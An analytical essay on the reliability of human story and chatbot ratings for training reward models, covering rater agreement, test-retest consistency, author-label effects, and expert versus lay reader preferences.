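Xie and colleagues gave the same rating form to crowd workers and to fifteen volunteers from their university, nearly all of them PhD students. The volunteers generally agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did. The correlations between the volunteers' enjoyment ratings were 0.32 for the five-sentence stories, 0.54 for longer fiction and 0.35 for news. The volunteers read a different set of stories, which may account for some of the difference.

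The crowd workers had also been heavily screened. Xie and colleagues first had 100 workers score seven stories, including one by a person and one by a very simple program that chose each word based on the previous two. To pass, a worker had to give the human story at least 3.5 on average and the program's story no more than 2. Only ten passed. Seven of the researchers' colleagues, none of them from an English-speaking country, had found the difference obvious, giving the human story 4.5 on average and the program's story 1.4.

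This helps to explain why studies of crowd workers can reach such different results. Xie and colleagues cite *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), which warns that the quality of crowd work varies greatly and that workers don't share a standard for what each score means. Xie and colleagues' own trial supported this warning, as the same task gave quite different results at different times of day. Chhun and colleagues took from Karpinska and her co-authors the idea of showing raters a human-written story.

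Testing whether raters can tell a sensible story from a string of barely connected words removes people who aren't reading, but it can't identify people who are good at judging emotion, because anyone who reads the stories can pass. Professional readers and ordinary readers could also each agree perfectly among themselves and still want different things from a story.

### What happens when every story is competent?

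Most of these ratings are of stories that no current language model would write. HANNA's machine-written stories come from GPT-2 and systems of its generation, and the best of these systems averaged 2.47 for empathy, compared with 3.22 for human authors. The weakest model in Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's study averaged 32 out of 100, and the strongest, GPT-4, averaged 80. These datasets are now mostly outdated as evidence of how well models write, and they may overstate how much raters would agree about better stories.

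An ICC depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how consistently people rate them. Suppose the differences between stories have a variance of 4, and everything else that affects a single rater's score also has a variance of 4. The ICC for one rater is then 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.50. If we remove the bad stories, the variance among the rest might fall to 1, and the ICC would fall to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. The raters would be just as careful as before, but much of their earlier agreement came from telling good stories from bad ones.

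Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's scores suggest how much harder the task could become when the stories are all good. The average scores of the four best sources (GPT-4, Claude, the human writers and Bing Chat) all fell between 69.5 and 80.2. The individual scores for the human-written stories alone had a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Some of that spread reflects real differences among the five writers, but disagreement among raters could easily hide a ten-point gap between two good stories.

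There is little direct evidence on whether agreement has fallen. The Persian texts were all well formed, and the later study's low ICCs are what we would expect if competent texts are harder to tell apart. But its three-point scale and very short texts could also have lowered agreement, and two other raters had agreed much more closely on what appear to be the same texts. GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, wrote half of the texts.

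In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) noted how far models had advanced and added 384 stories by newer ones to HANNA. Language models scored the new stories in place of human raters, so the scores can't show whether people would agree about them.

A proper test would have the same people use the same form to rate stories by current models and published authors, with some weak stories mixed in. Researchers could then calculate the ICC with and without the weak stories. Reporting the variance between stories separately from the remaining variance would also help, because a lower ICC could mean either that the stories are more alike or that raters are less consistent.

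The agreement figures above may overstate how much raters agree on the comparisons used to train a reward model. In training, raters often compare two drafts that the same model wrote for the same prompt, and these are likely to be closer in quality than two stories taken at random from a research dataset.

### Error or taste?

An ICC of 0.15 for one rater means that 15% of the variation in single scores comes from differences in the stories' average appeal. Some of the other 85% may be error, because a rater is tired, skips a paragraph or picks almost at random between a 3 and a 4. Taste may also contribute. Maria, whose father labelled his cupboards, will probably always find the story about Ruth's father more moving than most people do. Raters may also differ in how strict they are or, as Anna and Tom did, in how they understand the form.

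We can write a single score as a sum:

score = the story's average appeal + the rater's strictness + this rater's particular response to this story + error.

When each rater scores each story only once, a rater's taste can't be separated from error. If Maria gives a 5 to a story that averages 3, she may have been deeply moved or she may have clicked the wrong number. Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem, because each new score is also an unknown mixture of taste and error.

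Two groups of raters can have the same level of agreement even if individual raters are much more consistent in one group. Suppose that all raters are equally strict and that the stories' average appeal accounts for 15% of the variation in single scores in both groups. In the first group, stable differences in taste account for another 70% and error for 15%. In the second, taste accounts for 15% and error for 70%. The ICC between raters is 0.15 in both groups. But if every rater forgot their first scores and rated the stories again, a typical rater's two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.85 in the first group and only 0.30 in the second.

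How a developer should handle low agreement depends on why the raters disagree. If they mostly make errors, the average rating from 24 of them comes close to what each would give without those errors, and it is worth paying for. If they mostly differ in taste, the average is just as reliable statistically, but it describes a compromise that may suit few of them. A model trained on it could write stories that many people find fairly moving but hardly anyone finds as moving as Maria found Ruth's.

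Repeated ratings by the same person are the most direct way to distinguish consistent differences between raters from random slips. Researchers can also collect many ratings from each person and test whether past disagreements predict new ones. If Maria has scored five stories about fathers above the average, and she does the same with the next five, chance is an unlikely explanation. HANNA might allow a limited version of this test, since three workers rated so much of it. Researchers could also record details about the raters, such as their age or what they usually read, and check whether similar people give similar scores. Random slips would not follow such patterns, although a shared misunderstanding of the form might.

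Manzoor and colleagues come closest to this last test. Their eight raters included two sisters from Pakistan, two Chinese friends and four Urdu-speaking colleagues. On the summaries, the sisters' scores for empathy had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.11 for all eight raters. On the full stories, the figures were 0.49 and 0.03. The researchers conclude that people who are close agree more, especially about subtle qualities. This would favour taste over carelessness as an explanation for disagreement, because sisters share much of their experience but have no reason to make the same careless mistakes.

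For empathy, however, that conclusion depends entirely on the sisters. The two friends agreed well about events in the full stories, with an alpha of 0.76, but their alphas for empathy were negative for both summaries and full stories. The four colleagues hardly agreed about empathy at all. Even the sisters' figures are uncertain, because they come from only ten pairs of stories. Their empathy scores on the full stories had a correlation of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Eight raters form 28 possible pairs of raters, so one pair could stand out by chance.

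The study is no clearer about culture. Manzoor and colleagues say in their summary that disagreement about empathy seems to be independent of cultural background, but they say in their discussion that background and culture significantly influence how people read the stories. The study included too few people to support either claim. A more convincing study would need many pairs of relatives and friends, pairs of strangers from the same background, and enough stories to measure each pair's agreement separately.

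## Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

If Maria scores a story about a father's death much higher than everyone else does, asking her to score it again next month would help show whether she meant it. Few preference datasets allow this check. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets in which the same person had rated the same or similar items more than once, and they note that people rarely rate the same output twice in more widely used datasets. In HANNA, each rater scored a given story only once.

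The raters described below judged the same chatbot answers, harmful requests or medical dilemmas more than once. None of the items were fiction, so the results are only indirect evidence of how consistently people judge stories.

### Repeating a choice after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their pairwise choices. The study asked whether people like chatbot answers that use personal information about them. It had 87 people compare pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with facts about the person and one without. Raters could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

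Raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68.0%). Random choices would match half the time. When raters had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had first called it "slightly better".

To see what this implies about a single choice, suppose that a rater has a stable preference for one answer in each pair, but has a probability e of choosing the other by mistake. Her two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so

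(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68,

which gives e = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the "much better" choices and 0.29 for the "slightly better" ones. On these assumptions, one choice in five would teach a reward model the opposite of what the rater preferred.

Researchers could also easily mistake slips on this scale for differences in taste. Two people with identical tastes who each slip 20% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.36 if each side wins about half the time.

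But the estimate of e is very uncertain. With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, which puts e between 0.13 and just over 0.3. The real uncertainty is greater, because all the choices came from only ten people and one erratic rater could shift the result. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction, but in a sample this small it could be due to chance.

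The researchers also seem to have counted a second answer of "about the same" as a change, even though the rater had not reversed their preference. In the main study, raters gave that answer 18% of the time. If they gave it equally often on the repeat, ties would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changed answers. Without those ties, agreement would be about 83% and e would fall to about 0.09. Ties were probably less common on the repeat, since every repeated pair had first produced a preference, so the true value of e may lie between 0.09 and the earlier estimate.

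The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. We would get the same 68% if raters had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. Most of the changes would then not be mistakes, because raters would have no preference on those pairs. The Bradley-Terry model also allows for weak preferences. It treats an 80% chance of choosing A as a reward gap of about 1.4, so a rater who sometimes picks B may find the two texts fairly close.

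Choices between two drafts of a story might be less consistent than these. The researchers had a language model screen 100 candidate pairs for each person and keep the 15 with the largest differences that came from using personal information. Two openings that one model writes for the same prompt may differ much less. Some raters may also have remembered their first choices, since only three days had passed, and this would make them look more consistent than they were.

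### Four explanations for an inconsistent answer

Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1960s study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude, one of four types of response in their taxonomy.

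A rater with a constructed preference forms her view on the spot from whatever she happens to notice. She might choose Ruth's lasagne opening today because she likes the joke about the jars, and reject it next week because the same joke seems out of place in a story about grief. Her answer still contains some information about what she values. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a confusing scale or a rater who skipped the text. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, although even this may not be fully settled.

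The researchers applied the taxonomy to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They looked at 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type of response | Example of one person's scores | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a standard reply to "Hello" | 25 |
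| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

These examples show how far a person's scores can move, but not how often this happens. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, which excluded cases where someone gave an identical item nearly the same score twice. Their broader search found 683 pairs of near-duplicate items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of those pairs (20%). That figure includes items that were similar but not identical, which a rater could have good reason to score differently.

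Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of the similar pairs they scored. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a small number of fairly consistent raters supplied a large share of the pairs. The typical rater's figure would then be based on very few comparisons, so it is weak evidence that most people contradict themselves half the time.

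The division into types also depends on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues used the content being rated to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude follows largely from their definitions. Someone choosing between two stories has much more to judge than someone scoring "Hi there!", and constructed preferences may be the more likely problem for fiction. The researchers accept that constructed preferences can be useful for training. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn it. They object to learning from answers that reflect no preference, or from changes that depend on the order of presentation or superficial wording.

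In their other dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar requests. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of 673 comparisons, but this overstates the inconsistency because four of the pairs differed in meaning and the researchers expected one request in each to score higher. For the three pairs that meant the same thing in different words, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

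In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This is a reason to doubt that inconsistent answers always cancel out in an average. It doesn't establish that consistent people are better judges of harm, because a person who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look consistent when the scale leaves little room for variation. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not easily screen for consistent raters in advance.

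### Harder choices are less stable

The largest of these studies concerns moral judgement. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make repeated choices harder to recognise.

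Their results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Depending on the scenario, participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time. These rates are closer in meaning to e in the earlier calculation than to the 32% of chatbot comparisons in which the second choice did not match the first. If everyone departed from their usual choice at the same rate, two answers from one person would differ about 11% of the time for the most stable scenario and 32% for the least stable. The hardest kidney choices were therefore roughly as unstable as choices between chatbot answers.

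Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers analysed only those of the 1,410 participants who had passed every attention check and kept coming back. These people were probably more conscientious than the average crowd worker, yet their answers still varied.

Participants were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient and less so when each patient had several advantages. The researchers also estimated how hard each choice was for each person by scoring the two patients with a Bradley-Terry model of that person's other choices. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer.

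The exact percentages may not apply to fiction, since a story can't be reduced to eight facts in a table, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern. Raters should find it easy to reject a story that makes no sense, and to reject it again a week later. They will probably waver more between two competent drafts when one has a better ending and the other a more convincing narrator. As with agreement between raters, consistency measured on a mixture of good and terrible stories could look much better than consistency on the pairs developers now need to compare.

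### What if the rater believes someone else wrote it?

A score can also change for reasons outside the text. *Bot or not*, published in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026, tested the effect of readers' beliefs about the author. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, which was sometimes false.

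Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones. Readers scored a story about 3% higher when they believed a human had written it. An earlier version of the study, with 1,498 readers, found the same pattern. The effect of the label is easier to generalise than the gap between human and ChatGPT stories, because three stories of each kind are too few to represent human or machine fiction, whereas both kinds carried both labels.

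An average effect of 3% is small, but the effects on individuals may be larger. LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek report on the study, notes that readers with a more positive view of AI tended to give higher scores to stories with a ChatGPT label. So the same label could raise one person's score and lower another's.

Each participant in this part of the study rated one story once, so the experiment didn't test whether a rater gives the same score twice. It shows that similar groups of people score the same text differently when they believe different things about its author. A rater who changed her mind about the author between two readings might therefore change her score too, and this could easily happen if nobody tells her who wrote the text. In two further experiments, 905 adults read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed which was which. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52%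 in the other, so raters' guesses about authorship may be little better than chance.

Other experiments mostly had similar results. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, some of whom read ChatGPT's poems and stories and rated how good, creative and enjoyable they were. Business Insider India describes a study in which 696 readers scored poems on qualities including beauty and emotion. Readers tended to score a poem lower on nearly all of these qualities if they believed an AI had written it.

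*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* measured something closer to emotional resonance by asking participants how much they empathised with stories by people and by ChatGPT. The human stories averaged 4.01 and ChatGPT's averaged 3.83 when participants didn't know who had written them, and this gap widened from 0.18 points to 0.49 when they did. In another comparison, stories that ChatGPT based on the participant's own story scored 0.34 points above the human ones, but that lead shrank to 0.09 points and was no longer statistically significant when authorship was revealed.

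In both comparisons, the result shifted about 0.3 points against ChatGPT when participants knew the author. This evidence is less well controlled than the experiment with false labels, because the stories depended on what each participant had written, so the texts were not exactly the same. But it suggests that beliefs about the author can affect how much empathy people report, as well as how good they say the writing is.

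It is less clear whether the label changes the reader's experience or only the score. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people, some of whom believed a human had written it. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) reports that readers claimed to prefer human work but were willing to spend as much time and money on the story whichever label it carried. Their ratings may therefore have partly expressed an opinion about AI authors. However, *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people understood identical metaphors faster and found richer meanings in them when they believed a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program. This suggests that a belief about the author can affect the reading itself.

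If a rater knows that a model wrote both openings in a pair, her opinion of AI authors may have little effect on her choice, because it applies to both. Her opinion is more likely to bias the training data when she scores stories one at a time, or when she compares a human story with a machine's and tries to guess which is which.

### Has the reader changed?

A changed answer isn't necessarily an error. A rater reading Ruth's story for the second time already knows that Ruth will eat the lasagne and put the dish back in its labelled cupboard, so the ending can't surprise them again, but they may see more sadness in the labels. If they lower their score for surprise and raise their score for emotion, both sets of scores could be accurate. A rater whose father died between the two readings would also have good reason to respond differently.

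Keswani and colleagues raise the same problem for moral choices. If a participant changes her answer about who should receive a kidney because she has thought more carefully, there is a case for training an AI system on her later answers. But the system should ignore the change if she was just tired, and her choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

Their study provides some evidence that the inconsistency was more than random slips. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Slips equally likely in every session would reduce agreement by the same amount whether the sessions were two days apart or ten. But a lasting change doesn't necessarily come from deeper reflection. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, either because they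 had worked out what mattered to them or because they had found a quicker way to make 60 similar choices.

Asking a third time would help distinguish a random slip from a lasting change. Suppose a rater picks Opening A in January and Opening B in February. If her preference is stable and she slips at random, her first two choices don't show which opening she prefers, so either is equally likely in March. If she now prefers B, she will usually pick it again. When raters give scores, researchers could also check whether the average changes. If knowing the ending makes a story less surprising, most readers' surprise scores should fall on the second reading, whereas random slips would raise some scores and lower others.

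Developers mostly want to predict a first reading, since few people are likely to read a chatbot's story twice. If rereading changes the experience, low test-retest agreement may understate how dependable first reactions are. Memory can make them look more dependable than they are, because a rater who remembers giving a 4 may repeat it to seem consistent. A longer wait makes her less likely to remember the score, but leaves more time for her tastes and circumstances to change. Researchers could repeat some stories within one session and others after several weeks, much as Keswani and colleagues did with their kidney patients. If raters were nearly as inconsistent within an hour as after a month, changes in their tastes or circumstances would be a poor explanation for the inconsistency.

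## Do scores from one audience hold for another?

Expert and lay readers can prefer opposite texts from the same pairs, so the result of a comparison may depend on which group cast most of the votes. Culture, age and life experience ought to matter even more for relatability, but their effects are harder to isolate. Lay readers also disagree so much among themselves that it is doubtful whether they form a single audience.

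### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work and a description of what the passage should contain. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with one by a model and asked readers which was better written, without saying who wrote them.

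Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, but never one that included their own work. Nineteen lay readers, from a pool of 516 people with college degrees but no specialised literary training, also judged each pair. The writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and the lay readers about 57%. Lay readers had also scored ChatGPT's stories slightly higher in the experiment with false author labels.

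These percentages take some working out because the paper mostly reports odds ratios, which are 0.13 for the experts and 1.82 for the lay readers. An odds ratio of 0.13 looks like an eightfold preference for human writing, and the researchers describe it that way. But each judgement enters their statistical model twice, once for each passage in the pair, and this squares the ordinary odds. The probability of choosing the AI passage is therefore

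p = √OR / (1 + √OR),

where OR is the odds ratio. For the experts, this gives 0.27, so they preferred the human passage by a little under three to one.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each, and compared the new passages with the human ones. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, the experts 57.8% of the time and the lay readers 69.9%. In the first round, the figures for GPT-4o alone, rather than the average for all three models, were 19.3% for the experts and 62.1% for the lay readers, according to the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula.

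The experts' preference changed far more than the lay readers', and clichés may be part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject passages that AI-detection software easily identified as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. Lay readers didn't penalise such passages. According to Revista Bula, Dhillon told an interviewer that over-explained emotions and worn-out metaphors had bothered the experts.

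One example is a scene from Han Kang's *The White Book* in which a young woman gives birth alone and the baby dies. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o described the child's brief life as "a candle flickering in a relentless wind". In the fine-tuned version, the mother fills "the biggest rice bowl with water" and puts it on the stove. A reader who has seen the candle image many times may find it tiresome, while another reader may find it moving.

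The researchers asked about writing quality and, in a separate task, about faithfulness to the author's style, but not about emotional resonance. Even the same set of readers can judge quality and style differently. For the Kazuo Ishiguro imitations, 94% of the votes on style favoured the AI passage, but only 49% of the votes on quality did.

The groups may also differ in more than training. The experts earned $7.50 for each quality comparison and the lay readers about $15 an hour, so some of the gap could come from how closely each group read. The experts were also judging work by people from similar programmes, and may have recognised a style that those programmes teach. Loyalty to other writers is a less convincing explanation, because the experts would then have still preferred the human passages after fine-tuning.

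The models in the study are now several generations old, and the fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones. The gap may therefore be larger or smaller for current models. A larger but less controlled comparison gave a similar result for general readers. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in The New York Times in 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages.

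### How the mix of raters can change the winner

Suppose a developer combines expert and lay votes in one dataset without recording who cast them. If lay readers supply a share s of the votes, the expected share for GPT-4o's passage before fine-tuning is

0.621 × s + 0.193 × (1 − s).

This reaches 50% when s is 0.307 / 0.428, or about 0.72. The dataset therefore favours the human passages unless lay readers cast more than about 72% of the votes.

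| Share of votes from lay readers | Votes for GPT-4o before fine-tuning | Votes for GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 58% |
| 50% | 41% | 64% |
| 72% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 58% | 69% |
| 100% | 62% | 70% |

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the earlier votes would give the AI passage a reward 1.43 lower than the human passage's if it used only the experts' votes, and 0.49 higher if it used only the lay readers'. If lay readers cast 72% of the votes, the model would give both passages the same reward, even though experts preferred the human passages by about four to one and lay readers tended to prefer the AI ones.

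The exact tipping point is uncertain. Using the average for all three models instead of GPT-4o's figures moves it to about 76%, and the uncertainty in the experts' preference alone could put it anywhere from 68% to 80%. It also applies to the average over many pairs, so the result for any one pair could change at a different point or not at all.

Most developers who recruit whoever is available would probably get lay raters, because experts are scarce and expensive. In the study, lay raters cast 86% of the votes. If the researchers had counted every vote equally, GPT-4o would have won with about 56%. Giving the two groups equal weight would have reduced its share to 41%.

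Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by reporting the groups separately, but they pooled the votes when comparing results for individual authors. The fine-tuned model won more than half the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors. Each author's result combines 72 votes, only nine of them from experts, so these results mostly reflect the judgments of lay readers.

After fine-tuning, the mix of the two groups would change the size of the reward gap but not the winner. A mix of raters that was harmless for one model's writing may therefore be harmful for another's.

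### Are there two kinds of reader?

Earlier comparisons of human and AI writing had also given conflicting results, with lay readers often favouring the AI and experts favouring the human authors. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain the conflict by working out what each reader valued. They combined five existing datasets, with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 raters.

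The researchers measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, vocabulary, how many themes it covered and how positive its language was. For each rater, they paired stories that the rater had scored differently and calculated how the two stories differed on each feature. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these differences which story had the higher score. The rater's profile was a record of how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

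A clustering algorithm, given no information about who was an expert, sorted the profiles into two groups. One consisted mainly of lay readers, whose choices the models predicted largely from sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mainly of experts, whose profiles gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes in sentiment.

The profiles are useful only if the models can predict choices that weren't in their training data. Marco and colleagues tested them on new pairs and found that random forests did better than a simpler method, but they show the scores only in a plot, without exact figures. A new pair may also contain only stories that were already in the training data. If that data includes a rater's preference for Story A over ten others, it is easier to predict the same rater's choice between Story A and an eleventh.

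Many of the profiles also rest on very few stories. The creative-writing students who judged the stories about Ignatius J. Reilly and the pterodactyl each scored 13. Those stories can form up to 78 pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the 13 scores. With 17 measurements for 13 stories, a model could easily fit a student's scores by chance.

A more serious problem is that each dataset used only one kind of rater:

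| Texts | Raters | Where their profiles fell |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students | Mostly the lay group |
| 1,056 short stories from HANNA | 10 crowd workers | Mostly the lay group |
| 65 pterodactyl stories of 250–1,200 words | 10 creative-writing students | Both groups |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words | 6 literary experts | Mostly the expert group |
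| 48 stories of 1,000–2,400 words | 7 critics and writers | Mostly the expert group |

The business students had little chance to show an interest in rhetorical variety, because the 80-word film synopses they read contained on average fewer than two kinds of rhetorical device, compared with about ten in the longest stories. These students made up nearly seven in eight of the lay readers, so the lay profile may mainly describe how they judged very short synopses.

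The expert profiles could be misleading for a similar reason. In the 600-word synopses, the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron's language was close to neutral in sentiment on average, while GPT-4's was strongly positive. Critics who preferred Pron for his jokes would still appear to care about sentiment, because a model can easily use sentiment to tell his synopses from GPT-4's.

Some evidence suggests that expertise does matter. HANNA's stories are quite different from the short film synopses, yet both sets of lay readers fell mostly into the same group. The creative-writing students split between the groups, as we might expect from people partway through their training, but their stories were also intermediate in length, which could explain the split instead. The direct comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence because experts and non-experts judged the same pairs.

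The profiles also don't show whether experts and lay readers find different stories moving. The sentiment measurements describe a story's words, not readers' responses to them, and Marco and colleagues list emotional resonance among the qualities their method doesn't capture well.

### Culture, language and life experience

Relatability should vary more between audiences than quality does, because it depends on the reader by definition, whereas a reader can recognise that a story is well written without seeing their own life in it. A sixty-year-old who has cleared out a parent's house may recognise every object in Ruth's story, while a twenty-year-old student may relate more to a story about sharing a first flat. If most raters are students, an average relatability score will mostly reflect how close a story is to student life.

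To measure such differences, researchers need to have different groups read the same texts, and to compare more than the groups' average scores. Suppose one group gives Ruth's story a 4 and the flat-sharing story a 3, and another gives them a 3 and a 2. Both groups put the stories in the same order, so the second group may just be stricter. If the second group instead gives Ruth's story a 2 and the flat-sharing story a 3, the groups prefer different stories.

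Manzoor and colleagues had eight people from different backgrounds judge the same ten pairs of true stories. This is the right kind of design for comparing audiences, but the study was too small to separate the effects of culture from those of friendship or chance. The study's Urdu stories can't be used for this comparison because they were different texts and only Urdu speakers rated them.

Other datasets that cover two languages have the same limitation. *Beyond Correctness* has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs, but the two sets contain different texts and were judged by separate groups of raters. If a reward model predicts the English choices better, it may process English better, or the English pairs may be easier. The result can't show whether English and Chinese readers would choose differently between the same two stories.

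The synopses by Pron and GPT-4 show one way to improve such a comparison. Three experts read GPT-4's synopses in Spanish and three bilingual experts read its synopses in English, and GPT-4 scored higher in English on most criteria. This could mean that the bilingual panel was more generous, but both panels also scored Pron's 60 synopses in Spanish, so researchers can compare those scores to check whether one panel was generally stricter. Shared texts would be just as useful in a study of two cultures. The texts could also be translated, but the effects of a poor translation could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

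All the readers in the study of personalised health stories were over 60, so the study can't show whether younger people would relate to the same narrators. The 516 lay readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues all had degrees and were native-born residents of the United States or Britain, so their votes are better evidence about that population than about readers in general.

### How much literary taste do people share?

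Even readers with similar backgrounds may want different things from a story. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people from English-speaking countries to each read 100 pairs of texts and pick the one they preferred in each pair, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were extracts of about 150 words from classic and modern fiction, poetry, amateur stories and writing by language models. Three people judged each pair.

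Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.14 across the groups of three and ranged from about −0.02 to 0.38. If each side is chosen about half the time across all pairs, a kappa of 0.14 means that two people choose the same text 57% of the time. About 14% of the variation in individual choices is then shared between people, and the rest is a mixture of personal taste and error.

Prediction offers a way to separate the two, because a model can learn someone's taste but can't predict random slips. We can start by asking how well a model could do if it knew only what readers in general prefer. If a text's share of the vote is d away from one half, the chance that two readers agree is

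½ + 2d².

For an average agreement of 57%, the typical size of d is √0.035, or about 0.19. A model that always picked the more popular text would therefore predict one person's choices correctly at most 69% of the time. A model would need information about that particular person to do clearly better.

Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other 10, repeating this until every choice had served as test data. These models averaged 75.8% accuracy. A model trained to predict the majority choice of the three readers reached 67.7%, and the researchers conclude that shared preferences are harder to model than personal ones.

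But both figures are too high because the researchers checked each model ten times during training and reported the result with the best accuracy on the test data. If a model guessed at random and was tested ten times on the same ten pairs, with fresh guesses each time, its best score would average about 74%, not far below the reported 75.8%.

The real inflation was probably smaller, because successive versions of one model make similar predictions. It was also probably much smaller for the majority choices, which had about 200 pairs in each test. With that many pairs, the best of ten random attempts would average only about 55%. Some or all of the apparent advantage of personal models could therefore come from their smaller test sets.

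Readers do have some preferences in common, and the evidence for this is more secure. Without seeing any of the ratings, o4-mini, a general-purpose language model, predicted the majority choices about as well as the trained model did. Its result didn't depend on picking the best of ten checks.

The researchers also asked people about their reading habits and what they valued in a text, including whether it "arouses feelings". The answers differed widely, but adding them to the models did little to improve predictions. A developer therefore probably can't replace a person's choices with a short questionnaire about taste.

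Some datasets include many more people but contain less information about each one. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues collected 44,226 choices made by 8,167 players in branching interactive stories written by AI. That is an average of about 5.4 choices per player, which is very little evidence of what one person likes. A player might also pick an option out of curiosity without finding the story moving.

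Researchers could test personal taste better by having each person judge a few hundred pairs and setting some aside that are never used to select a model. If the model predicted a person's choices on those pairs better than the majority's preferences did, that would be good evidence of a stable personal taste.

### Whose judgement should count?

One view is that trained readers notice qualities that other people miss. In the first round of comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts agreed with each other about quality more than lay readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.67 and 0.12. Experts also pointed to the same details when they explained their choices. In one comparison, two of the three experts separately objected to a metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

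The experts' change of mind also supports this view. They rejected GPT-4o's passages when the prose was full of stock phrases and accepted them when it wasn't, without knowing who wrote either version. A developer who wants to know whether a model overuses clichés may learn more from three careful experts than from twenty people who don't notice clichés.

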